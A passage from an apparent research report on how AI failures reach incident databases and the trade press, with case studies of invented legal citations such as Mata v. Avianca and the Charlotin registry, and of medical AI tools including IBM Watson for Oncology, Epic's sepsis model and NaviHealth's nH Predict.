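| Detection | 60% | 600 | 20% | 200 |
| Attribution | 80% | 480 | 50% | 100 |
| Recording | 95% | 456 | 60% | 60 |
| Disclosure | 70% | 319 | 10% | 6 |
| Capture | 50% | 160 | 50% | 3 |
| Scope | 90% | 144 | 80% | 2 |

AI failures in court briefs and credit decisions are equally common, but the database ends up with about 60 times as many from court briefs. The largest difference at any single filter is sevenfold.

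Real rates are unknown, but the contrast matches what Mengesha and colleagues predict. They expect databases to favour sudden, dramatic and obviously AI-related harm to articulate English-speaking victims. Their example of the harm databases are least likely to record is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No single applicant can see the pattern, and the lender may replace the model before anyone notices it.

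Trade reporters can help most with attribution and disclosure. They may realise that a billing error came from an AI tool, or persuade an employee to hand over a record. They can do much less about detection when, for example, a rejected applicant doesn't know that anything went wrong.

Suppose a banking newsletter begins to cover credit tools and reports six more of the 60 recorded failures in the table. The number of reported failures doubles from 6 to 12, and the newsletter's subscribers have twice as much information. But if the newsletter is behind a paywall, the database might capture only 10% of its stories. If 80% of those are in scope, the six extra reports add about half an entry, which raises the database's expected total only from 2.4 to 2.9. Researchers can partly correct for selective reporting with statistics, but they first need some evidence of how many failures are left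 out.

### How attention changes over time

These pass rates change from year to year. Growing media attention can raise the count even if failures don't become more common, but each failure also becomes less newsworthy as failures become familiar. The first lawyer to cite an invented case is national news, while the five-hundredth may get a line in a local legal newspaper.

Trout and colleagues see both effects in the AI Incident Database and suspect that the second is much stronger. The number of recorded incidents involving generative and other frontier AI roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, while business spending on access to frontier models grew 25-fold. Safer systems could explain part of that gap, and so could editors losing interest. We can't separate the two from these figures alone.

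Coverage also shifts between subjects. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, found that robots were among the most prominent subjects in the AIID's reports from 2015 to 2018, but coverage of them then fell significantly. Reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI surged in 2023. They attribute a drop in the database's reports in 2022 to a limitation in data collection rather than to fewer incidents.

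Trade publications may cover routine failures for longer than general news outlets do, because even a tenth case can affect how readers do their jobs. But their editors get tired of repetition too, and may replace individual stories with an occasional round-up. A round-up can give the number of cases but leave out the dates and details that an incident database needs.

### The Post Office Horizon case

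Reporting a failure early does not ensure that anyone acts on it. The best-known British example involved accounting software rather than AI. The Post Office introduced Fujitsu's Horizon system in its branches from 1999. Its bugs created false shortfalls in the accounts of subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches. The Post Office demanded that they repay the money and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted between 1999 and 2015, about 700 of them in cases brought by the Post Office.

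*Computer Weekly*, a trade magazine for IT professionals, published an investigation by the reporter Rebecca Thomson on 11 May 2009. In it, seven subpostmasters described unexplained losses that they blamed on the Post Office's Horizon system. The Post Office denied that the system was at fault, and prosecutions continued for years.

| Later event | Date | Time after the article |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators hired by the Post Office report that bugs had affected 76 branches | July 2013 | 4 years 2 months |
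| The High Court rules that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls | December 2019 | 10 years 7 months |
| The Court of Appeal quashes 39 convictions | April 2021 | 11 years 11 months |
| Parliament quashes hundreds more, after a television drama about the case | May 2024 | 15 years |

*Computer Weekly* reported the problem more than a decade before the High Court ruled on it, but this did little to protect the people whom the Post Office was still prosecuting. One reason was that English courts presumed a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, so defendants had to cast doubt on software they could not inspect. The article's seven similar stories were also a strong sign of a bug but not proof, because they came from people with an obvious motive to blame the computer.

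The article's clearest effect was to help the victims find each other, as many subpostmasters had believed they were the only ones with the problem. Alan Bates, one of the seven, brought a group together later in 2009, and 555 people eventually joined the lawsuit that led to the High Court ruling. During that case, their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors in Horizon. The Post Office could have asked Fujitsu for the log in 2009 and checked the seven stories against it.

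## Law: invented citations in court filings

American federal courts record the filings in each case on a docket, a dated list that the public can read, often for free on the website CourtListener. A failure in a legal brief is therefore much easier to date than one inside a bank or a hospital.

The typical failure is an invented citation. Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and a chatbot asked to find such decisions may make some up, including judges' names and quotations. This is a form of "hallucination", the usual term for false material that a language model presents as fact.

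### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case because Mata had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wrote the response. His firm's research subscription did not let him search federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he took to be a kind of search engine. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* quotes at length from the statement in which he explained this to the court. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the response because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court.

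Most of the dates below come from the judge's account, Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). The rest come from *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (Willison, 2023), a blog post by a software developer who reconstructed the story from CourtListener.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Days before the first press reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | LoDuca files the brief with the invented cases | 87 |
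| 15 March | Avianca's lawyers tell the court they cannot find most of the cases | 73 |
| 11 April | Judge Kevin Castel orders LoDuca to supply copies of eight cases, and adds a ninth the next day | 46 |
| 25 April | LoDuca files eight supposed decisions, six of them from ChatGPT | 32 |
| 26 April | Avianca's lawyers write to the judge to question whether the decisions are authentic | 31 |
| 4 May | Castel writes that six decisions appear to be bogus, and orders LoDuca to explain | 23 |
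| 25 May | Schwartz admits in an affidavit that he used ChatGPT | 2 |
| 26 May | Castel threatens Schwartz and the firm with sanctions too | 1 |
| 27 May | The *New York Times* and the Volokh Conspiracy report the case | 0 |

The court docket showed problems with the citations more than two months before the press reported them, but it confirmed that AI was involved only two days before. On 15 March, 73 days before the first press reports, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they had "been unable to locate most of the case law". Their letter of 26 April, 31 days before the reports, described failed searches of two legal databases. Neither document mentioned ChatGPT, which Schwartz first named in a filing on 25 May.

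A careful reader could have worked out sooner that ChatGPT was involved. Willison noticed that five of the attachments filed on 25 April were scanned screenshots of ChatGPT, recognisable by an arrow from its interface. Bart Banino, one of Avianca's lawyers, told The New York Times that they also had an inkling that a chatbot was involved. A reporter with an alert for "ChatGPT" would probably have missed the case until 25 May, but an alert for "non-existent cases" could have caught Castel's order of 4 May.

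Lawyers were joking about the court papers on Twitter by 26 May. The next day, the *Times* published Weiser's *Here’s What Happens When Your Lawyer Uses ChatGPT* (2023) and the law professors' blog ran its own post, though it is unclear which appeared first. If the blog counts as trade press, the trade press tied with general news. Otherwise, the trade press probably came second, since ABA Journal's *Judge finds out why brief cited nonexistent cases* refers readers to both earlier reports.

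The *ABA Journal* asked Schwartz and LoDuca for comment but got no usable comment from either. The *Times* had already interviewed Banino and a professor of legal ethics, so in this case the general newspaper did more original reporting. On Above the Law, a legal news site, Joe Patrice objected to the *Times* headline and to blaming ChatGPT for a bad brief.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 on 22 June. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's brief of 15 March or his orders in April. The opposing side's brief was therefore the earliest warning in the case, and the lawyers, who were best placed to act on it, ignored it.

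Publicity seems to have had a quicker effect elsewhere. By 30 May, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, was requiring lawyers to certify that their filings contained no AI-generated text or that a human had checked it. The press reports were only three days old at that point, although Castel's order had been on the docket for almost four weeks.

### The database entries for Mata

The AIID lists the case as *Incident 541*, with 58 reports. Five come from publications for lawyers: the *ABA Journal*, Above the Law, *Canadian Lawyer*, *Bigger Law Firm* and the Australian *Law Society Journal*. The Volokh post is a sixth report for that audience. Most of the others are general or technology news, and nearly all of them recount the same court papers.

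AIID editors dated the incident 4 May 2023, the day Castel first ordered an explanation. Under their current rules, they would date it 1 March, when LoDuca filed the brief.

The entry shows no submission date, but it was added by 18 July 2023, when the newsletter *AI Incident Roundup* (Janet Schwartz and Khoa Lam, 2023) listed it among the new incidents for May and June. The AIID was therefore at most 52 days behind the press, or at most 34 if editors added the entry by the end of June. It could have been only a day or two behind.

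The OECD's AIM entry, *Federal Judge Bans Unverified AI-Generated Legal Filings After ChatGPT Hallucination Incident* (2023), is dated 30 May, which is not necessarily when the case became public. The entry covers both Schwartz's brief and Starr's order but takes its title from the order, so a researcher who looked only at titles could easily miss that AIM contains the Mata case.

### What lawyers' publications added

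The legal press did not break the Mata story, but professional outlets published other material that the incident databases would have struggled to capture. On 23 January 2023, 37 days before LoDuca filed the brief, *Law360* ran "Evaluating the Legal Ethics of a ChatGPT-Authored Motion" by Aimee Furness and Sam Mallick. The article covered a hazard rather than an incident, so the AIID could at most have listed it as an "issue".

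The *Law360* article appeared early enough to help Schwartz, but nothing suggests that he saw it. He recalled reading articles about the potential benefits of AI for lawyers. His firm, which could not search federal cases, may well not have subscribed to *Law360* either. William Johnson, chief judge of the federal court in New Mexico, cited the article nine months after it appeared, in October 2023, when he warned a woman representing herself about the invented cases in her filing.

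In the same opinion, Johnson wrote that this seemed to be only the second time a federal court had dealt with such a filing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Six Federal Cases of Self-Represented Litigants Citing Fake Cases in Briefs* shows he was mistaken. An appeals court had noted in August that a brief cited nonexistent cases, and a New Hampshire judge had done the same a week before Johnson. The post also mentions a motion filed in Ohio on 9 May 2023, in which one side pointed out the other's invented citations. Eugene Volokh, the blog's founder, had not seen it mentioned anywhere before.

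That motion had been on a public docket for more than five months and predated press coverage of Mata. Public records are of limited use as a warning if nobody reads them. The blog collected obscure filings, which gave its readers a better idea of how common the problem was than a federal judge had.

Another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *A Partner at a Big Firm … Received Memos with Fake Case Cites*, quotes a message from Dennis Crouch, a law professor at the University of Missouri. Crouch had just spoken to a partner who had received memos with fake citations from at least two associates (junior lawyers). Such memos are internal research, so the partner presumably caught the errors before they reached a judge, in which case no court would have a record of them.

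This is weak evidence, because the partner told Crouch, who told Volokh, and the post gives no firm, date or AI tool. Crouch was replying to a message about ChatGPT, but he didn't say that the associates had used it. Still, if the account is accurate, two cases at one firm suggest that many more invented citations circulate inside law firms than reach a court.

Occasionally a trade report is the only record of a failure. In May 2023, the *Law Society Gazette*, the magazine for solicitors in England and Wales, reported that someone representing themselves in a Manchester court had relied on made-up citations. It is unclear whether the court issued a formal decision. The case is now listed in a registry of AI hallucinations, with the *Gazette* as the source.

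### The Charlotin registry

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, created the registry. In April 2025, he realised that there was little data on hallucinations in legal work and began collecting cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, *ABA Journal*).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes legal decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and did more than mention it in passing. An accusation by the other side is not enough, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The Manchester case also appears to be an exception. The rule excludes the memos that Crouch described, and any brief that a lawyer withdraws before the judge comments on it.

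The registry's strength is its coverage, but because of this rule it will usually be late. It dates Mata to 22 June 2023, the day of the fine, which was 113 days after LoDuca filed the brief.

Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags information. In a version of Charlotin's list with 912 cases, 50 decisions are dated 11 to 22 December 2025, and 12 of those entries name the person who supplied them. Jesse Schaefer supplied ten, and Volokh and Robert Freund supplied one each. None of the 12 credits a trade publication. Like the AIID, the list seems to depend a good deal on a few keen people.

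Willison (2025) counted 116 court cases involving invented citations, from 12 countries, in May 2025. By the end of that year there were 712, about 90% of them decided in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The total reached 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November. Willison had guessed in 2023 that the Mata story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, but two years later he called this naive.

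Training and punishment do not always prevent invented citations. One lawyer in the December 2025 entries had already been sanctioned in another case and had taken a course on generative AI.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert cites Charlotin's 2026 figures of 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools. He also doubts that hallucinations are a major problem for the courts, because he does not think there are many cases, all things considered.

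Some of the decline may come from a delay in finding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Yet Bloomberg Law reported a total of only 712 at the end of December 2025. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin found about 230 of the older cases, roughly a quarter, after the year had ended. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way, and the fourth quarter still had more than five weeks left.

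#### Lawyers and people representing themselves

Most of the people in the registry are not lawyers. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports more than 2,000 decisions, more than 800 of them involving licensed lawyers. The December 2025 entries are split similarly, with 21 lawyers and 29 people representing themselves.

People who represent themselves aren't doing so as a job, so for a comparison with the trade press, about 800 cases is a better measure of AI failures at work than the full total. The other cases still affect lawyers' work, because opposing lawyers and judges have to spend time checking the citations.

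#### Differences between countries

The registry is probably most complete for the United States, where court information is easier to obtain. Vaquill, a legal AI vendor, counted 1,492 American cases among the 2,184 listed in October 2026, or 68%. Other countries may have fewer failures, or fewer decisions that Charlotin can find.

National trackers can fill some of the gaps. The barrister Matthew Lee had collected 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by 28 October 2026 (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). A month later, the *Guardian* reported that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian*, 2026).

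The two counts differ in scope, so Lee's larger number does not mean that the Bureau missed 75 cases. Lee's count includes suspected cases from the whole of the UK and is not limited to 2026, while the Bureau searched one year's published judgments from England and Wales. The Bureau also looked for other problems, which a tracker of invented citations would not normally include. In one case, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence.

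### How much of this the incident databases contain

In mid-2026, the registry had 1,455 cases of one kind of failure in one setting, almost as many as the 1,460 incidents the AIID had from every sector.

The two totals measure different things, however. The registry counts court decisions, so a lawyer who files the same invented case in two lawsuits could produce two entries if both judges object. The December 2025 list also contains two entries, with slightly different spellings, for what looks like the same Michigan appeal. The AIID counts events, and it can list an event as a "variant" of an existing incident, without a separate entry, if the causes, harms and AI system are the same. In principle, hundreds of briefs with invented citations from ChatGPT could go under *Incident 541*, though that entry currently shows no variants.

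Nobody appears to have matched the registry against the AIID or AIM case by case, but the AIID's numbering gives a rough upper limit on its overlap with the registry. Mata was incident 541, and the database had added only about 920 incidents of all kinds after it by mid-2026. Even if each had been a separate court filing, they would have matched less than two-thirds of the registry's cases at the time. The real share must be far lower, since the AIID also covers deepfakes, self-driving cars and much else.

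A very small sample supports this. The registry has four cases dated May or June 2023: Mata, the Manchester case, one from Western Australia and one from Maine. Only Mata is among the 18 new incidents that Schwartz and Lam list for those months. AIID editors may have added the other three later, and four cases are too few to estimate a rate.

AIM also has some cases, such as the OECD's *Utah Lawyer Sanctioned for AI-Generated False Legal Citations* (2025), which covers Richard Bednar, whose brief contained a nonexistent case from ChatGPT that a law clerk had included. But AIM relies on press coverage, and most cases in Charlotin's registry are probably too minor to get any. Charlotin lists only a warning or no sanction for 28 of the 50 December entries.

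A specialist registry built from court decisions appears to cover invented citations much better than either general database does. The trade press has helped to publicise the registry, but its information comes mostly from judges.

### From invented cases to false quotations

Charlotin also classifies the errors, and Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, lists the main types as invented cases, false quotations from real cases, misrepresentations of real cases, and reliance on cases that a court has since overturned. The last three are harder to spot because the cited case exists.

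In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, observed that the problem of invented citations now often takes the form of false quotes. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports the remark. The court also cited Charlotin's registry by name.

Individual examples go back much further, and opposing lawyers usually found them:

- **March 2023:** Avianca's lawyers complained that the few real cases in the Mata brief did not support the points for which Schwartz had cited them.
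- **October 2023:** The Volokh Conspiracy quoted a motion in a Wisconsin dispute. Of the 15 cases in the other side's brief, only three existed, and the quotations in the brief did not appear in any of them.
- **September 2025:** A Texas judge said a lawyer was likely to face a fine for false quotations from at least six cases, in a hearing covered by Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney’s AI Mistakes* (2025).

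The professional blog published an example 28 months before the Fifth Circuit's remark, and Bloomberg Law, a trade publication, published one five months before it, but neither said the pattern had changed. The appeals court seems to have been the first to say so clearly, though an earlier paywalled article could easily have gone unnoticed.

By December 2025, false quotations, the newer problem, seem mostly to have appeared alongside invented cases rather than replaced them. Among the 50 decisions from that month, 40 involved at least one invented case and 22 at least one false quotation. Only six had a false quotation without anything wholly invented. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which covers incidents up to the same month, also puts fabricated citations first.

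On 16 November 2026, *Texas Lawyer*, a regional legal newspaper, reported that fake citations were becoming less common and that subtler errors might be taking their place. Advice to lawyers has also adapted. In July, Langham (2026), writing for Maryland's bar association, told lawyers to read the cases, check the quotations and make sure each case supports the argument.

This may be partly because invented cases have become easier to catch. Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener, offers a free tool that looks up whether a cited case exists. Hicks explains that the tool cannot check whether the case supports the lawyer's point, which still takes a careful reading. Specialist research products also make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal tools that look up documents before answering,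 though newer versions may do better.

A fall in the registry's total would then be hard to interpret. Suppose lawyers use automatic checks to remove every invented case but still misdescribe real ones as often as before. Judges would notice fewer errors, the registry would grow more slowly, and legal reporters would have fewer sanctions to write about. Hicks also describes research in which even the strongest AI models sometimes dropped a client's good arguments or conceded points unnecessarily. A judge has little reason to write about these failures, so they would probably never reach the registry.

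A Delaware dispute over legal fees shows how such errors can survive a correction. In January 2026, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day to using AI without checking the citations, and filed a new version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer had removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. Software that checked only whether the cases existed and the quotations were accurate would have missed them. The defendants' lawyers read the new version and objected again.

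## Medicine: clinical algorithms, insurance decisions and device reports

Court dockets are public, but when a doctor or an insurer relies on a faulty prediction, the evidence usually stays in confidential records until a researcher, an employee or a patient's family comes forward. Between 2017 and 2023, the health-industry news site STAT investigated three prediction tools, and in each case part of the story was already public.

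### IBM Watson for Oncology

IBM sold Watson for Oncology to hospitals as software that could recommend treatments for individual cancer patients. STAT published its first investigation of the product on 5 September 2017, and Scientific American republished it as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. The reporters interviewed dozens of doctors, executives and AI experts, and watched doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, train the system.

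They found that Watson's recommendations came entirely from what those doctors had taught it, not from data on which patients survived. Some customers did not know this. A doctor at a Florida hospital described Watson's advice to patients as "a worldwide consultation".

Others had questioned Watson before STAT did. In February 2017, MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Texas, had cancelled its Watson project after spending $60 million. The technology site Gizmodo had run a critical story, and a conference poster had reported that South Korea's national insurance did not cover the breast cancer treatment Watson recommended most often. STAT added an unpublished result from Denmark, where doctors at one hospital agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases and decided not to buy it. General news coverage followed within a day, when the Boston public radio station WBUR interviewed one of the STAT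 reporters in *After 3 Years, IBM's Watson Disappoints In Cancer Care* (2017).

STAT's second report, *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (25 July 2018), contained much more new information. It drew on slides that Andrew Norden, deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, had presented in June and July 2017. According to the slides, one or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using invented patient cases. There were 635 cases for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer.

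In one example, Watson recommended the drug bevacizumab for a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning about fatal haemorrhage. Norden also wrote that IBM's studies of how often Watson agreed with doctors were designed so that negative findings were unlikely. *Fortune* reported the story two days later in Morris's *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (2018).

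IBM's managers had therefore known of these criticisms for about a year before the public did. In June 2017, the month of Norden's first presentation, the head of Watson Health told STAT that doctors would revolt if she took the product away.

It is less clear that anyone was hurt. The slides mentioned no harmed patients, and Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bevacizumab recommendation came from a system test. The error would be a hazard under the OECD definition, but the AIID lists the case as *Incident 225* and names cancer patients among those allegedly harmed.

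Both articles in that entry come from health industry publications: STAT's 2018 report and a summary of it by MassDevice, a news site for the medical device business. AIID editors dated the incident 7 April 2017, 151 days before STAT's first investigation, without explaining why in the entry.

Later research supports STAT's finding that Watson suited some countries poorly. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the 96% agreement that IBM publicised for lung cancer with a later Korean study of colon cancer. Watson's top recommendation matched the doctors' choice in 48.9% of those cases, or 65.8% counting other treatments it listed as acceptable. Agreement fell to about 20% among patients aged 70 and older. Some of the disagreement reflected local guidelines and insurance rules, so not all of it was Watson's error.

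### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill within days. Epic, the largest American seller of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis. A journal reported problems with the model before journalists did.

On 21 June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. An external validation tests a model on patients whose data its developers did not use. The researchers reviewed 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults in the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes, and they counted an alert if the score reached 6. They checked the alerts against a definition of sepsis that combined official surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes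 and clinical signs.

Mind Matters' *An Epic Failure* (2021) sets out the results:

| | Stays with sepsis | Stays without sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Model raised no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have faced about seven false alarms for every correct alert. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. An alert could have helped these patients most, but they made up only 7% of all sepsis cases.

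The study also measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

Several summaries wrongly reported this number as accuracy. For example, KFF Health News' *Popular Sepsis-Predicting Algorithm Not As Accurate As Touted, Study Finds* gave the model's overall accuracy as about 63%. The table shows that the model classified about 80% of stays correctly, which is still unimpressive because a model that never raised an alert would have been right 93% of the time.

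The university announced the study in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, so general reporters did not need the trade press to find it. The Verge, a technology news site, had covered it by 23 June, according to the University of Michigan School of Information. The *Washington Post* followed on 26 June with a story that noted Epic's objections, according to ASCP's *Sepsis Prediction Tool Used By Hospitals Misses Majority Of Cases, Study Suggests* (2021). Trade coverage included a STAT news story and Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (2021).

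STAT's investigation appeared on 26 July, 35 days after the study. Duke AI Health, a research centre whose director STAT interviewed, also says the investigation followed a series of academic studies. But STAT had new evidence that a study of one university's hospitals could not provide, as summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Employees of several major health systems told STAT that the model often failed to identify sepsis in advance and frequently raised false alarms. STAT also found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms and making other technical upgrades.

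Epic told Becker's that the payment programme was voluntary and accepted sepsis models from other vendors. The company also cited a hospital group that had reported a 22% fall in sepsis deaths after using Epic's model. The Verge covered the payments on the same day as STAT.

An even earlier warning, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* by Bennett, Russell and colleagues, had received less attention. It appeared in February 2019, 28 months before the Michigan study, and tested the model on 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals. The model's AUC was 0.73, better than the 0.62 of the hospitals' existing warning score but below Epic's range. The model also reached its alert threshold a median of seven hours after the patient's first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Doctors may therefore have already suspected sepsis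 before many of the alerts.

Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, concluded that the model was moderately accurate. Their threshold and definition of sepsis differed from the Michigan team's, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, a medical reporter who read the paper could have asked Epic about the late alerts two years before anyone else did.

#### How the databases recorded it

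The AIID entry, *Incident 123*, has six reports, including two from the trade titles Fierce Healthcare and Becker's Hospital Review but none from STAT. Yet the entry's description closely follows STAT's wording, referring to "inaccurate and irrelevant information on patients, contrasting sharply with their published claims". STAT had written of "inaccurate or irrelevant information" that contrasted sharply with the company's published claims. Mind Matters quotes that passage, and an editor probably took the wording from there.

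The incident date is 1 August 2021, 41 days after the study came out and six days after STAT's investigation. The OECD's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Algorithm Fails to Accurately Detect Deadly Infections in Hospitals* (2021) uses 21 June, the day the study came out. Neither page shows when its entry became public.

The AIID's incident numbers allow a rough estimate of when its editors added each case. If they number incidents in the order they add them, they added Epic (123) first, then Watson (225), then Mata v. Avianca (541). The Epic entry cannot be older than the June 2021 study, and the Mata entry was in the database by July 2023. The Watson entry would then have appeared between three and five years after STAT's 2018 report, and the Epic entry at most about two years after STAT's investigation. The Watson comparison is rather unfair, because the AIID did not open to the public until late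 2020.

#### What Epic changed

In October 2022, STAT reported that Epic was overhauling its sepsis model, as did Becker's Hospital Review in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Hospitals train the new version on their own patients' data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The timing does not show how much the Michigan study, press coverage or Epic's own plans contributed to the change.

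The new version is better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, but it still produces many false alarms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Performance varied considerably between hospitals, and only a small share of alerts were correct.

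### nH Predict and Medicare Advantage

Private companies run Medicare Advantage plans, which are publicly funded health insurance mostly for Americans over 65. Many of these companies hired NaviHealth to manage the nursing home stays of patients who had left hospital. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar people in a database of six million and predicts when the patient will be ready to leave the nursing home. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought NaviHealth in 2020.

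In KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines* (2024), the STAT reporter Bob Herman recalls that the story began in November 2022, when a source who ran nursing homes mentioned in passing that insurers were attributing their refusals to pay to an algorithm. Herman took this to his colleague Casey Ross, who covered AI. Nursing homes lose money when an insurer stops paying, so in this case part of the industry shared the patients' interest in exposing the problem.

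| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| November 2020 | A judge orders payment for a Wisconsin woman's care, which UnitedHealthcare had cut off days after the algorithm's predicted discharge date |
| April 2022 | Federal inspectors report that Medicare Advantage insurers denied care by using criteria stricter than Medicare's |
| December 2022 | Medicare officials propose limits on insurers' use of their own criteria |
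| 13 March 2023 | STAT's first article describes the role of algorithms in denials |
| April 2023 | Medicare officials issue the final rule, to apply from 2024 |
| 11 July 2023 | STAT reports internal complaints from NaviHealth staff |
| 14 November 2023 | STAT reveals NaviHealth's 1% target, and patients' families sue UnitedHealth in Minnesota |

Much of the evidence in STAT's first article came from public records that nobody had put together. The article opens with Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself. A federal judge later called the insurer's reasoning "at best, speculative". A federal database shows that appeals against Medicare Advantage denials rose 58% between 2020 and 2022, but not which denials involved an algorithm. The Pulitzer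 Prizes' *Finalist* includes the full article and later parts of the series.

The later articles contained more entirely new information because the first one had prompted current and former employees to get in touch. In messages from 2021, about two years before the public learned of the problem, NaviHealth staff complained that the company was cutting off payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics.

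Other documents showed that in 2022 managers expected staff to keep patients' total time in nursing homes within 3% of the algorithm's predictions, and that in 2023 they tightened the target to less than 1%. Under the 2023 target, if the algorithm allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay about one day longer between them.

UnitedHealth denied using the tool to refuse care and said medical directors made these decisions under Medicare's criteria. Several former employees told STAT that the algorithm itself was useful and that the problem was how managers applied it. Testing nH Predict's accuracy might therefore not have revealed the failure. If the allegations are true, the failure still counts as an AI incident, because the definition covers harm from a system's use as well as from its malfunction.

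Medicare officials proposed the April 2023 rule three months before the first article in the series appeared, although the series is often credited with changing the rules. Goldsmith Awards' *Denied by AI*, for example, credits the series with prompting federal regulators to issue new rules. The series may have strengthened the final version or encouraged enforcement, and officials told STAT in November that they were looking into the allegations.

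General news outlets, including CBS News, covered the Minnesota lawsuit that month, eight months after STAT's first article, though others may have picked up the series earlier. In January 2026, the law review article *AI-Generated Denials* treated STAT's series as a forerunner of the lawsuit. Health reporters apparently still had more to report in October 2024. Their professional association, AHCJ, had just suggested nine follow-up stories, according to its article *STAT's "Denied by AI" series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

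### The FDA's device reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs the main American system for reporting faulty medical devices, but that system was of little use in these three cases. STAT noted that the agency evaluates AI that doctors use to detect disease, but not the tools insurers use to decide what to pay for. *AI & Transparency*, a teaching case from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, reports that the FDA first cleared an AI tool for detecting sepsis in 2024, and that the tool came from a company other than Epic. For software the FDA does not oversee, trade journalism may be the closest substitute for a reporting system.

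Manufacturers file most of the reports on products that count as medical devices. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause such harm. Hospitals and nursing homes have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

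A report includes the device's name and maker, the date, the outcome for the patient, standard codes for the type of problem, and a written account that may be only a few sentences long. The FDA has published these reports, without patients' names, in its MAUDE database. In March 2026, it began moving MAUDE and its other adverse event databases into a single system, the Adverse Event Monitoring System.

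It is often hard to tell from a device report whether AI played any part in a failure. If a scanner that uses AI to outline organs marks one in the wrong place, the nurse who reports it may write only that the image was wrong, without knowing whether the sensor, the AI or the person holding the probe was at fault. The researcher also has to know that this model of scanner contains AI, which usually means checking the FDA's separate list of AI-enabled devices.

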